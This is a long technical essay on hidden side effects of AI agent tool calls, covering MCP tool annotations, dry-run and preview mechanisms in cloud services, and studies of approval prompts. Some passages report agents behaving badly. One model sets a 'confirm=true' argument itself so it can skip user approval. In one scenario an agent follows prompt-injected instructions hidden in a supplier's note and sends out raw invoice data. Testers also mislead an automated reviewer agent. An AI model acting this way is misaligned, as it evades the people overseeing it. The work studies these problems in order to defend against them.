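The two parts of the definition treat exaggeration differently. A tool is inconsistent if its description says it searches cloud files but it searches only local ones, whereas a warning about an email it never sends is acceptable because the second part covers only effects missing from the description. This is sensible for safety, but a developer could satisfy the second part with a long list of warnings that nobody reads.

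Undeclared side effects come in three kinds. For a tool described as "search local files by name", they could look like this:

- **Resource overconsumption:** before searching, the tool builds an index of the whole disk. The formal definition counts an effect of this kind only if its cost is above a threshold.
- **State mutation:** the tool changes the folder's permissions so that every user of the computer can edit it.
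- **Data leakage:** the tool uploads the search term to a server elsewhere.

Shi and colleagues found real tools that were just as misleading. One was described as converting a PDF on the user's computer but uploaded the file to an outside service. Another was supposed to repeat a message back to the user but also added a secret key from the computer's settings.

The most worrying case for a reviewer is a tool that submits orders to the MAX exchange. According to its description, the tool shows a confirmation prompt before each order, but the code submits the order directly. A reviewer who approved the call, planning to check the details at the confirmation prompt, would find that the order had already been submitted.

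### How the checker works and what it misses

Shi and colleagues built a program to check tools written in Python. It works in four steps:

1. It finds the tool's description and the function that runs when an agent calls the tool.
2. It collects the project's other functions that this one uses, up to three levels deep, and picks out sensitive operations such as network requests.
3. It asks a language model whether the description and code are consistent, and separately asks whether they are inconsistent.
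4. If the two answers differ, it asks the model to compare the reasons for each and decide.

On real tools, the first question alone caught only 47% of the inconsistent ones. The second question caught all of them, but about one in five of its reports of inconsistency was false. Asking a language model only whether everything looks fine is probably not enough to review tools.

The program examined 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers and marked 1,907 (9.93%) as inconsistent. But 2,170 of the tools had no usable description to compare with the code. Among the 17,030 that had one, it marked 11.20% as inconsistent. Only 183 of the 2,214 servers accounted for 60% of the inconsistent tools.

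People checked a sample of 400 of the program's verdicts to measure its accuracy. In this sample, 96.00% of the tools it marked as inconsistent really were (its precision), and it found 97.46% of the inconsistent tools (its recall).

The recall figure is probably too high for the full set of tools. The researchers took 200 tools that the program had marked as inconsistent and 200 that it had passed, although it passed about eight times as many as it marked. The people checking found five inconsistent tools among the 200 that had passed, or 2.5%. Applying both error rates to the full set gives:

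*correctly marked: 96% of 1,907 ≈ 1,831*

*missed: 2.5% of 15,123 ≈ 378*

*recall ≈ 1,831 ÷ (1,831 + 378) ≈ 83%*

By this estimate, about 13% of tools with descriptions are inconsistent, compared with the 11.20% that the program found. The correction is rough because it depends on only five missed tools, and the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 94%.

The largest group of these inconsistencies, 35.4%, consists of tools whose descriptions list functions they don't have. Undeclared side effects make up 24.8%, about 473 tools, or 2.8% of those with descriptions. That count is somewhat low because Shi and colleagues put each tool in one main category. The order tool, for instance, is presented as safer than it is and also has an undeclared effect.

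The check that produced the 2.8% figure covers only the MCP server's own code. Suppose a tool's description is "Deletes a storage volume", and its code sends `volumeDelete` to Railway. The tool passes because the two match, even if Railway then deletes the backups as well. The same goes for a tool that edits a Jira issue and thereby emails its watchers. Many of the hidden effects in earlier sections happen in the service behind the tool, where this method can't detect them.

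The study also doesn't show how accurate the four hints are. It compared the code with each tool's name, arguments and written description, but not with its annotations.

### One label for every call

Suppose that every developer filled in all four hints correctly. A reviewer would be better off, mainly because they could spend less time on tools that really do only read. But the hints would still miss most of what makes the earlier examples risky:

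| Call | Accurate hints | What the hints leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Read ten rows of the 40 TiB click table | Read-only | The $250 charge |
| Move Ana's salary spreadsheet to the Planning folder | Makes changes, not destructive | 198 new readers |
| Close 40 Jira issues | Makes changes, not destructive | Up to 1,000 emails or more |
| Delete customer 310 | Destructive | Whether the server deletes 1 row or 49 |
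| Run a database command | Destructive | Whether this command only reads |

The second row follows from MCP's contrast between "destructive" and "additive". Giving 198 people access to a file is purely additive, as are sending emails and starting a subscription. A rule that asks for approval only when a tool is destructive would allow all three without approval.

New labels could help with the first three rows. If a tool were marked "may cost money" or "may change who has access", the reviewer would at least know what to check. Developers could start using these labels now, since MCP lets them add custom fields to a tool, although ordinary clients won't support them.

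For the last two rows, no true-or-false label on the tool is enough, because the answer differs from call to call. MCP sends the label with the list of tools, before the model has chosen any arguments, so it has to cover every call that anyone might make:

*destructive(tool) = true if any allowed arguments, with any stored data, could destroy something*

The destructive label applies to `execute_sql` because even one command it can run, `DROP TABLE`, deletes a whole table. If an agent sends 100 commands and 95 of them only read data, a client that follows the label will still show 100 warnings. The user will soon learn to click through them all, including the five that matter. Marking the tool as non-destructive would remove the necessary warnings along with the unnecessary ones.

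When a tool's effect depends on its arguments, the developer can split the tool so that each part has an accurate label. For example, one tool could run only queries that read data, and a second could run everything else. The first should connect to the database with a read-only credential, because otherwise its label is an unverified claim. MCP's tool list can depend on the user's credential, so the server can hide the second tool from users who don't have permission to change data.

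Splitting a tool doesn't work when the effect depends on stored data. If one tool deleted customers with orders and another deleted customers without them, the agent would have to know about the orders before it could choose a tool. The nineteen emails are even harder to label in advance, because the developer of `book_room` can't know which customers have ticked the invitation box.

The annotations group is considering labels that change from call to call, which could cover these cases. The server would have to check the arguments and the current data before producing each label, so the label would be closer to a preview than to documentation. The label also couldn't arrive with the list of tools, which clients may store and reuse, for five minutes in the specification's example.

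Written documentation, unlike a true-or-false label, can state how the effect depends on the stored data. For example, "Also deletes the customer's orders and their order lines" is accurate whether the customer has no orders or 12. A reviewer who reads it still doesn't know how many records the request will delete, but does know which ones to count before approving it.

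## Finding out the effects before the call is made

The rooms company's server could count customer 310's orders itself and report the total before deleting anything. Many services accept this kind of request, which checks or simulates an operation without carrying it out. Developers call it a dry run, a validation, a plan or a preview, but the name doesn't reliably indicate how much of the operation the server works through. Depending on the service, a successful response may confirm only that the caller has permission, or it may list everything that would change.

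### Checks of permission and validity

EC2, AWS's service for renting virtual machines, checks very little. The caller adds `DryRun` to an ordinary request, such as this one to terminate a machine:

```
Action=TerminateInstances
InstanceId.1=i-1234567890abcdef0
DryRun=true
```

According to AWS's *Identity-based policies for Amazon EC2*, the server checks authorization in a dry run but does not carry out the operation. It returns `DryRunOperation` if the caller has the required permissions and `UnauthorizedOperation` if not. A reviewer would get the same response for an idle test machine as for the machine that takes every booking.

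A `DryRunOperation` response doesn't guarantee that the real request would have succeeded, although AWS defines it that way. AWS's *How do I troubleshoot InsufficientInstanceCapacity errors* explains that a launch can fail because AWS has too few free machines in that location. The dry run checks permissions, so it presumably can't detect the shortage.

A successful dry run can also look like a failure, because AWS lists `DryRunOperation`, the code for success, among its error codes. In KMS, AWS's service for encryption keys, a dry run always returns an error, and the caller has to read the reason to learn whether the real call would have worked. An AI agent that treats every error as something to fix might remove the `DryRun` argument and send the real request. More agents will encounter this argument as AWS adds it to more services. Classmethod's *I Tried Out "DryRun"* (2026) reports that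 AWS added it to Kinesis Data Streams, a service that carries data between programs, on 1 September.

*Change validation*, one of Google's API design guidelines, describes an optional field called `validate_only`. If the caller sets it to true, the server should send the same status code, headers and body as it would for the real request. It must run every check it would run on the real request, and fail if it finds that request would fail.

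If the rooms company followed this guideline, a trial booking might return:

```
{"room": "204", "day": "2026-05-12", "hour": 10}
```

The preview would show which Tuesday the server selected. It lacks the booking number because, under the guideline, services omit identifiers that they generate only for real objects. It also leaves out the nineteen invitation emails, because it copies the real response and so omits any effect that the response doesn't mention.

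Google's services differ in how they use the `validate_only` field. Google Ads returns only errors for a `validate_only` request, so a successful result contains nothing to review. Some operations didn't support the field when cv (2020), in *partialFailure and validateOnly not supposrted with UserListservices*, tried it, but the server refused the request with an explanation. In *How to initialize a Google Ads Client Service*, Maia (2021) set `validate_only` on the client object, the part of the program that sends requests, and the requests changed real data. The field belongs in each request, so the program had probably set a property that nothing read. To confirm that a request is only a trial, a developer should look for the field in the request itself.

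### Estimates of what a request will cost

A BigQuery dry run returns the number of bytes a query would read. For the ten-row query on the 40 TiB table, it returns 43,980,465,111,040, which the reviewer still has to convert into a cost of $250.

Google Cloud qualifies its example dry-run result with "Assuming the tables are not modified". Several of its code examples also turn off cached results for the dry run, so the estimate is for a full read even if BigQuery could answer the real query from the cache for free.

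Stripe previews a whole invoice. To see what moving Ana's firm from the $100 plan to the $200 plan on 15 May would cost, a program could send:

```
POST /v1/invoices/create_preview
subscription=sub_1a2b
subscription_details[items][0][id]=si_3c4d
subscription_details[items][0][price]=price_5e6f
subscription_details[proration_date]=1778803200
```

The last number is the start of 15 May 2026, written as seconds since 1970. The response lists each charge or credit and a total. Stripe's *Create a preview invoice* describes two modes. The default, `next`, would give the $250 the firm owes on 1 June. The other, `recurring`, leaves out the adjustment for May and would give the usual monthly bill of $200. A reviewer who saw only the first figure might think the plan costs $250 a month.

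This preview would probably also reveal the missing quantity in the earlier example, where an update turned 40 seats into one. The firm should owe $1,400 on 1 June ($1,200 for June and $200 for the rest of May), but with one seat the preview would show a credit of $355.

### Predicted changes to infrastructure

Terraform, a program from the company HashiCorp, manages cloud resources such as machines, disks and networks. Developers list the resources they want in a configuration file, and Terraform sends the API requests that create, change or delete them. Before sending these, it can produce a plan. HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* gives the steps:

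1. Terraform reads the current state of the resources that already exist.
2. It compares the configuration with that state.
3. It proposes the changes that would make the resources match the configuration.

A plan that deletes a database's disk might end like this:

```
# volume.bookings_db will be destroyed
Plan: 0 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

The developer's own name for the disk appears here, which is much easier to judge than an identifier like the one in the PocketOS request. But the plan also depends on the options used to create it. With `-refresh=false`, Terraform skips the first step and ignores changes people have made outside it, which HashiCorp warns could make the plan incomplete or incorrect. With `-target`, the plan covers only the selected resources and the ones they depend on. A reviewer who sees the output without the command can't tell that anything is missing.

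Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, has a similar operation called what-if. It takes a file written in Bicep, a language for describing Azure resources, and predicts how deploying the file would change those resources. In an example from Microsoft's *Bicep What-If*, the new version of a file omits one of a virtual network's two subnets. The result lists the removed subnet by name, a deleted `Owner` tag and a wider range of network addresses.

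What-if can report changes that won't happen. If the file omits a property that Azure fills in by default, the result may list the property as deleted, although Azure will set it again during deployment. Microsoft calls this "noise". The `reference` function, which looks up a value from another resource, also causes false alarms. What-if can't evaluate it, so it compares the current value, such as `true`, with the text of the expression and reports a change every time.

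Missed changes are more dangerous. A Bicep deployment can contain other deployments, but what-if stops expanding them after five minutes, 500 nested templates or 800 resource groups, whichever comes first. It labels the remaining resources `Ignore`, which normally means that a resource isn't in the file and the deployment won't touch it. So a resource labelled `Ignore` may still change, because what-if may not have checked it.

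Sometimes what-if leaves out a whole group of resources because it can't determine their identifiers before deployment. Recent versions of Microsoft's command-line tools display a warning when this happens. Version 2.74.0 of the Azure tool also leaves out these resources but displays no warning.

### Kubernetes and the programs it calls

Kubernetes runs much of the real operation and stops before saving the result. The caller adds one argument:

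```
POST /api/v1/namespaces/shop/pods?dryRun=All
```

The server checks permissions, fills in defaults and passes the object through its admission controllers, which can change or reject it. It then returns the object it would have saved, so a reviewer can read the defaults. Google's staff had no such output to check when they left a field blank for UniSuper.

Some admission controllers are part of Kubernetes, including ResourceQuota, which limits how much each namespace can use. *KEP-576*, the design document for Kubernetes' dry runs, lists ResourceQuota among the controllers with possible side effects, since a trial request shouldn't use up a real quota. Kubernetes' developers could fix these built-in controllers but not admission webhooks, which are separate programs that a company registers and that Kubernetes calls while it handles a request. A webhook might, for example, reserve a network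 address in another system.

Kubernetes requires each webhook to declare its side effects in its configuration. The sample in Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* sets `sideEffects: None`. The other value in current use is `NoneOnDryRun`, for a webhook that normally has side effects but skips them when the request is marked as a dry run. Materialize reproduces the field's definition, which also allows `Some` and `Unknown` for webhooks registered under an older version.

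If a dry run would reach a webhook that doesn't support dry runs, Kubernetes rejects the whole request with `400 Bad Request` rather than call the webhook and risk real side effects. The caller doesn't learn what the request would do, but also doesn't get a preview that looks complete while leaving out the webhook.

This caution can break other software. Koski's *Juju 2.8 creates admission webhook without dry run support* describes a cluster where Juju, a tool for deploying applications, had registered such a webhook. Istio, which manages network traffic, checks the existing infrastructure as it starts. It could not finish starting, and Koski traced the problem to the webhook. Juju's developers later released a fix.

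The rule also depends on accurate declarations, because Kubernetes cannot confirm that a webhook marked `None` has no side effects. In the current version, developers can choose only between `None` and `NoneOnDryRun`, so they must declare for every new webhook that trial requests have no side effects.

A Kubernetes dry run doesn't save any objects, and Kubernetes' background programs act only on saved objects, so the result leaves out their work. A dry run of creating a Deployment returns the Deployment but not the Pods it would start. A dry run of deleting the `shop` namespace wouldn't list the disks that Kubernetes would destroy. According to the Knative project, whose software runs web applications on Kubernetes, its dry runs also don't contact external systems, so they don't, for example, look up the packaged program (the "image") that the application needs.

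Each of these previews stops at the edge of the service that offers it:

| Preview | Proposed request | What it would miss outside the service |
|---|---|---|
| EC2 `DryRun` | Terminate a machine | A partner's program that relies on the machine stops working |
| `validate_only` | Book room 204 | The building firm schedules a receptionist |
| BigQuery dry run | Replace a table with a query's result | A customer's dashboard shows the new figures |
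| Stripe invoice preview | Move Ana's firm to the $200 plan | The firm's bank declines the payment |
| Terraform plan | Replace a machine, giving it a new address | The building firm's program still uses the old address |
| Azure what-if | Remove a subnet | An office that connects through the subnet loses its connection |
| Kubernetes dry run | Start a new version of a website | The image store has no such image, so the website never starts |

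### A draft preview for MCP tools

MCP has no standard preview yet, and its static hints have to cover every possible call to a tool. SamMorrowDrums (2025), in *SEP-1862*, proposes a way for a client to ask about one call at a time. The author is Sam Morrow of GitHub. The client sends the tool's name and intended arguments in a new request, `tools/resolve`. For the `execute_sql` tool, the exchange might look like this:

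```
{"method": "tools/resolve",
 "params": {"name": "execute_sql",
            "arguments": {"query": "SELECT * FROM bookings"}}}

{"tool": {"name": "execute_sql",
          "annotations": {"readOnlyHint": true,
                          "destructiveHint": false}}}
```

The server returns the tool's definition with hints specific to this query. The client can then skip the warning for this query but still show it for one that deletes a table. In the earlier example of an agent that sends 100 commands, the user would get five warnings instead of 100 if the server classified every command correctly. Clients that don't support the new request can keep using the static hints.

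An early draft returned only the hints. Morrow changed it to return the whole tool definition after another developer warned against needing a separate check for each kind of information. Later extensions could then add a cost estimate or the permissions that a call needs, though the draft doesn't define these. Morrow supports adding permissions with an example from GitHub's MCP server. One tool reads both public and private repositories, so the server has to request access to private code even from a user who wants only public code.

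The returned definition includes the rules for the tool's arguments, and these could differ from the rules the client followed when it wrote the arguments. A reviewer pointed out that the draft didn't explain what the client should do in that case.

The four hints would still be true-or-false values, so this version could mark a deletion as destructive but not report that it removes 49 rows. An untrusted server could also give false hints about one call as easily as about a whole tool.

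The proposal is the draft on checks before a call from the Model Context Protocol (MCP) charter mentioned earlier. It became a draft in February 2026, when it gained a sponsor among MCP's maintainers. According to an automated message later posted on its page, 18 days had passed without activity from the sponsor. The proposal is still not part of the standard.

### Inferring effects when there is no preview

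Many services offer no preview, so some researchers try to predict a tool's effects from other evidence. Babu and Iyer (2026), in *Contract2Tool*, have a language model write a short "contract" for each tool:

*contract = (R, E, ρ, k)*

*R* is what the tool needs before the call, *E* is what the call produces, *ρ* is a risk label (low, medium or high), and *k* is an optional estimate of cost. A tool that updates a calendar event might need an event identifier, produce an updated event and have a high risk label.

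The model uses the tool's name, description, schema and documentation, and in some tests also execution traces. A trace records a call and the state before and after it. Anything that appears only in the state after the call is an effect. Software then translates the model's wording into a fixed vocabulary and rejects malformed contracts.

Babu and Iyer tested this on 100 invented tools for which they knew the correct contracts. The averages across several models were as follows, where F1 combines precision and recall and 1 is perfect:

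| Evidence given to the model | Needs (F1) | Effects (F1) | Correct risk labels | Fully correct contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 0.77 | 0.86 | 63% | 43% |
| Name and description | 0.72 | 0.86 | 67% | 44% |
| The above and the schema | 0.99 | 0.80 | 67% | 54% |
| The above and documentation | 1.00 | 0.77 | 67% | 51% |

Schemas and documentation helped the models find what a tool needs but made their predictions of its effects worse. In one example, several models predicted that a calendar search would produce a list of events, while the answer key listed the identifier of one event, because the next tool needs it. This is partly a dispute about wording, and Babu and Iyer accept that either answer can be reasonable. A third of the risk labels were also wrong, even with full documentation. Those errors are harder to excuse because a reviewer would probably rely on the risk label more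 than on any other part of the contract.

Traces improved the effects considerably. With documentation and traces together, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.98 on effects and got 77% of contracts fully right.

Babu and Iyer then used the contracts to decide which tools an agent could see at each step of a task. An overly strict contract hid the tool the agent needed, and an overly loose one exposed a tool it didn't need. The contracts Opus 4.8 wrote from documentation alone exposed the right tool in 84.1% of 283 steps and no tool in 7.8%. With traces, its contracts exposed exactly the right tool every time. Agents using these contracts completed 98% of full tasks, compared with 77.5% when they could see all 100 tools.

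This is good evidence that traces help an agent choose its next tool, but weak evidence that they can warn anyone about hidden effects. The tools and their results were simulated, and the traces came mainly from correct solutions to the benchmark's own tasks, so they were likely to contain the effects those tasks depend on. A real service's log may lack the rare effect that a reviewer most needs to know about. If an effect occurs in 1% of calls, independently, the chance that 50 traces all miss it is:

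*0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61%*

It would take about 300 traces to have a 95% chance of seeing the side effect at least once. The nineteen emails would never appear in traces from accounts without the team invitation setting, even in a million of them. Babu and Iyer recommend that people review the contracts of tools that send, delete or share things.

A language model can also simulate one call directly. A developer gives it the documentation, the proposed request and some of the stored data, and asks for the likely response and changes. A model could predict from Stripe's documentation that deleting a customer cancels the customer's subscriptions. But without the customer's record, it would have to guess how many subscriptions there are, and the developer couldn't tell from the output alone whether the number was a guess.

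Simulation is therefore more useful for identifying possible side effects than for confirming them. A model's output might include the fact that some booking systems email the whole team, and a program could then check the account's real setting with a read-only request. Simulation is also a harmless way to test an agent on dangerous tasks, since its mistakes don't delete any real data.

### Changes between the preview and the call

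Even a perfect preview describes the moment at which the server computed it. Suppose the rooms company adds a preview for deletions, and the extra order from the earlier customer example arrives during the review:

- **10:00:** the server reports that deleting customer 310 would remove 49 rows.
- **10:04:** a reviewer opens the preview.
- **10:07:** Ana's firm places the three-line order.
- **10:10:** the reviewer approves the deletion of 49 rows.
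- **10:11:** the program sends the request, and the server deletes 53.

The `If-Match` header described earlier may not help. It protects against changes to the customer's record, but a new order is a separate row and can leave that record unchanged. Comparing row counts isn't enough either, because the firm could cancel one order and place another of the same size.

A safer design gives the preview an identifier and ties the approval to it:

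```
POST /v1/customers/310/deletion-preview
{"rows": 49, "preview": "p_88f1"}

DELETE /v1/customers/310?preview=p_88f1
```

The second line is the server's response. When the DELETE arrives, the server works out the affected rows again and compares them with those in `p_88f1`. It has to compare and delete in one database transaction, so that no order can be added between the two steps. If anything differs, the server rejects the request and the reviewer gets a new preview.

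Frequent changes can make this impractical. If orders arrive at random at an average rate of *λ* per hour and a review takes *t* hours, the chance that no order arrives during the review is:

*P = e^(−λt)*

If two orders arrive per hour and the review takes 15 minutes, the approval is still valid 61% of the time. If the request waits overnight, it almost certainly fails. The reviewer could instead approve a limit, such as "at most 60 rows, all belonging to this customer", but would not have seen the last few rows.

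Terraform supports the stricter approach. A developer can save a plan to a file, send it for review, and then apply it. HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan* explains that Terraform performs only the changes listed in the saved plan. Terraform rejects the file if its record of the infrastructure has changed since it created the plan, but changes someone makes outside Terraform don't update that record. Without a saved file, a team may review one plan and apply another, so HashiCorp advises checking the final plan again.

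For a Stripe plan change, reusing the preview's `proration_date` keeps the adjustment for May fixed, as described earlier. But Stripe warns that exchange rates may move between the preview and the invoice, so an amount in another currency could change.

### Previews with their own costs and effects

AWS's *Testing your permissions* states that KMS charges for a dry run as it does for a normal request. Each dry run also counts towards the same request limit and appears in the activity log. An agent that tests every call first would therefore double its requests and could reach the limit sooner, after which AWS may reject its real calls.

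Previews can also expose data. A saved Terraform plan contains passwords and other sensitive values in readable form, even if Terraform hides them on the screen. A team that posts the file in a chat for review may be sharing its database password. The MCP draft has a related problem, because `tools/resolve` sends the arguments to the server before the user has approved the call. If the arguments contain private data, the server receives it even if the user then refuses the call.

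Previewing a change may require permission to make it. By default, Azure's what-if operation needs the same permissions as the deployment, so an agent that can run the preview can also deploy the change. With the `ProviderNoRbac` setting, what-if checks only for read permission on each resource. This is a better choice for an agent that prepares changes for someone else to approve, but the preview won't show whether the deployment has the permissions it needs.

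### Reactions that no server can compute

A preview could list everyone who would get an email about a canceled booking, but not what they would do after reading it. Nor could it show whether the supplier in Trofimov and Novikov's example would order materials after receiving an offer. A company can estimate such reactions from past behavior, and the average reaction to a common event like a price increase may be quite reliable. An average is much less useful for deciding whether to send one offer to one supplier.

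Reactions by other companies' software are more predictable in principle. Before a booking, the rooms company could send every subscriber a trial event and collect their answers, much as Kubernetes calls its webhooks. The building firm's program might reply that it would turn on the heating and schedule a receptionist for two hours. But each subscriber would have to support trial events, and pass them on to its own subscribers. If each of five subscribers has an independent 80% chance of supporting them, the chance that all five do is:

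*0.8⁵ ≈ 33%*

If the rooms company followed Kubernetes' rule of refusing to give incomplete previews, two thirds of bookings like this would have no preview. It could instead show the effects it knows about and list what is missing, with a line such as "building.example: no preview available". Someone approving a routine booking could ignore that line, while someone booking the whole building for a weekend could phone the building firm first.

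## What a reviewer needs to see, and whether seeing it helps

A line such as "no preview available" is useful only if the approval prompt has room for it, and most prompts have room only for a tool's name, its arguments and two or three buttons. The cases in the earlier sections suggest what else a reviewer needs to see.

### A record of consequences

MCP recommends showing a call's inputs to the user, but it has no standard format for the call's consequences. The review record below is a synthesis of the mechanisms described so far, and nobody has tested it in exactly this form. Each entry covers something that the method, endpoint and arguments left out in at least one earlier case:

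| Entry | What it contains | A case where it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The object's name, type and environment | PocketOS's production volume appeared only as `3d2c42fb-...` |
| Changes | What the server creates, changes or deletes, and how many | Deleting customer 310 removes 49 rows |
| Notifications | The people and systems that receive a message | Closing 40 Jira issues can send 1,000 emails |
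| Cost | The most the call can cost, and who pays | A query for ten rows costs $250 |
| Access | Who gains or loses access, and to what | Moving Ana's spreadsheet adds 198 readers |
| Undo | How to reverse the call, until when, and what remains | Reopening an issue doesn't recall the emails about it |

Each entry also needs a basis, because "nobody gets an email" could be a fact or a guess. Four labels cover the possibilities:

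- **Measured:** a program read the value from current data, or the server computed it in a preview. The value can go out of date before the call.
- **Declared:** the service's developers state it in documentation or a label, which may be wrong.
- **Inferred:** a person or a model estimated it from past calls or from similar services. Estimates of this kind tend to miss rare effects.
- **Unknown:** nobody has checked, or only another company could.

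The program that fills in the record should never leave an entry blank, since a reviewer will probably read a blank as "none".

### Raising a subscription from 5 to 50 seats

Suppose Ana's firm has 5 seats in a design program, at $20 per seat per month. At the start of 16 June, Ana asks an AI agent to get seats for the new starters. The agent proposes this:

```
POST /v1/subscriptions/sub_8d1q
{"item": "it_44c", "quantity": 50}
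```

A typical prompt would read roughly "update_subscription: it_44c, 50". The reviewer can't tell whether the firm has 5 seats now or 49, or whether the request adds 50 seats or sets the total to 50. A review record for the same invented request could look like this:

| Entry | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Design program, live account of Ana's firm | Measured |
| Changes | Seats rise from 5 to 50, and the seller issues an invoice | Measured |
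| People notified | The finance office gets the invoice by email | Declared |
| Systems notified | The firm's account-setup program gets a webhook | Measured |
| Reaction to the webhook | The program creates an account for each new seat, as it did the last four times | Inferred |
| Cost | $450 today, then $1,000 a month instead of $100, from the firm's card | Measured |
| Access | Up to 45 more people can open every shared design | Declared |
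| Undo | The firm can remove seats at any time, but gets no refund for the current month | Declared |
| Messages to the seller's partners | No information | Unknown |

The extra 45 seats cost $900 a month, and the seller prorates the first charge to $450 because half of June remains. A recurring charge has no greatest total unless the record also gives an end date. If nobody removes the seats before the end of December, the extra cost is:

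*$450 + 6 × $900 = $5,850*

If five people have just joined the firm, the right total was 10, and the agent has made an expensive mistake. A reviewer could suspect this from "up to 45 more people" without knowing anything about subscriptions. But the record doesn't show how many people Ana had in mind, so it should start with her original instruction.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, supports adding the instruction. The practitioners cared whether an action matched what they wanted, whether they could undo it, and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened. A saved copy of the record would help with the last.

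### What applications show now

Some applications have no approval prompt to add information to. Majeed and colleagues also found that 90.8% of MCP applications log at least some tool activity. The most common arrangement, in 40.0% of them, combines a log with switches for turning tools on and off, but has no approval step. A log might help Ana discover the 45 extra seats, but only after the firm has paid for them.

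In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced an ordinary MCP call through the code of 25 popular open-source applications and 16 popular toolkits for building agents, all with their default settings. Sixteen of the applications and all 16 toolkits ran the call without any approval step. Marking a tool as destructive made no difference in 39 of the 41 programs. Of the other two, Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, has fixed rules that take the label into account, and Qwen Code leaves the decision to a language model.

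The server could ask for confirmation instead, but Yao and colleagues estimate that 90% of destructive tools in the MCP registry have no confirmation step of their own. Some developers rely on the client to ask, although many clients don't. For example, a server for the mapping program QGIS skips its confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves".

Even tools that prompt the user for confirmation may be able to run without it. Yao and colleagues found 168 tools that by default prompt the user before a destructive action. Of these, 130 can still run if the application can't pass the prompt to the user. Most of the 130 then accept an argument such as `confirm=true`, which the model can set itself. In tests of a similar tool, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash set this argument on its first call in 135 of 160 runs, without asking the user. A reviewer who saw `confirm=true`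 in a request could easily assume that a person had agreed to the action.

These figures count programs and tools, so they don't measure the share of real calls that go unreviewed. AI agents also did most of the code reading, although a second agent agreed with the first on all 20 programs it checked.

Commercial products prompt users for permission more often. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) describe trying five of them, including Claude, ChatGPT and Codex, in May and June 2026. Most either interrupted the user frequently or handed decisions to an automatic reviewer that users could barely inspect or control. ChatGPT's chat mode requested approval for every action covered by a permission setting, and Michael and Roesner found no way to approve any of these actions in advance.

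### A second agent as the reviewer

Codex offers an automatic reviewer of this kind. Its coding agent works in a sandbox that limits which files and networks it can use. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that when the agent needs to go outside these limits, a separate agent can decide whether to allow it, instead of the user.

The reviewing agent gets the exact request and a compact transcript, which typically includes the user's messages and the relevant tool calls and results. It doesn't get the first agent's hidden reasoning. It can run read-only checks to fill gaps, but according to OpenAI it rarely does.

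For the seat request, the transcript would contain Ana's instruction and possibly a list of five new employees, so the reviewing agent might well catch the mistake. The reviewing agent wouldn't know about the price or the webhook unless one of the two agents had looked them up. Read-only checks could supply most of the measured entries in a review record, so running them more often would probably be worthwhile for calls that spend money or delete data.

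When a request is refused, Codex tells the agent not to seek the same result by a workaround. After three refusals in a row, it stops the agent's current turn. This partly addresses the case where an agent responds to an error by adding `force=true`.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720. It refused 90.3% of artificial test cases in which an agent overstepped, for example by weakening security or doing something irreversible.

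It isn't clear whether a person would do better, because Trębacz and colleagues give no human score on the same cases. They say that users approve commands without fully understanding the consequences and some give blanket permission to commands beginning with `python`. They also warn against treating the reviewer as a guarantee, since testers misled it.

The system reviews an MCP call only if the tool's annotations or the user's settings require approval. If a developer wrongly labels a tool as read-only, the reviewing agent might never receive the call.

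### What people approve when they see more

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers. Each volunteer used one screen to decide whether to approve each of 12 requests from an AI agent, half of which were unsafe.

In one scenario, a user tells the agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. A supplier's note contains hidden instructions, and the agent follows them by copying the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`. It then asks for permission to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so the request itself doesn't reveal the problem.

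| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The description and exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The arguments, the user's instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

On the last screen, a statement above the buttons explained that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent would send it to the auditor. The statement linked to the relevant events in the log, but the volunteers had to decide for themselves whether the request broke the user's rule.

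Showing people more facts accounts for most of the improvement. Organising those facts around the consequence reduced unsafe approvals by another 8.3 percentage points, but this could be chance. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate a reduction of 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. For violations that depended on several earlier steps, the volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each screen.

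People using the fuller screens also refused harmless requests slightly more often, which matters when most requests are harmless. If 100 of 10,000 requests were unsafe and the approval rates stayed the same, replacing the short description with the consequence screen would prevent about 31 unsafe approvals and cause about 580 extra refusals of harmless requests. In practice, the rates would probably change, because people who rarely see an unsafe request tend to stop looking for one.

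This is encouraging but indirect evidence for a review record. The missing facts in these scenarios were in the agent's earlier steps, whereas the team invitations and customer 310's orders are in a service's settings and database. The statements on the screen were also correct by design. A confident but wrong statement could mislead a reviewer more than a short description would, so the record needs its column giving the basis for each entry.

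### Measuring effects and disagreeing about "destructive"

A developer who controls a test copy of a service can measure many of its effects. In *CAREFUL-BENCH*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) did this for all 128 functions in part of a widely used test of tool calling. The functions belong to eight simulated services, including a file system, a trading account and a travel agency.

They called each function from a range of starting states and compared the service's data before and after:

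1. If no successful call changed anything, the function is a read. Otherwise it is a write.
2. If repeating a write with the same arguments never changed anything further, they classed it as idempotent.
3. The parts of the data that changed are what the function writes.

This produced 79 reads and 49 writes. It also revealed details that manual labeling could miss. For example, moving into a named folder is idempotent, but moving up to the parent folder is not, because each repeat goes up another level.

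The method can detect only the changes that a simulator represents. In this simulator, contacting customer support changes nothing, and placing an order doesn't reduce the account's balance. Similarly, a test of the room booking that compared only the bookings table would show the new row but not the nineteen emails.

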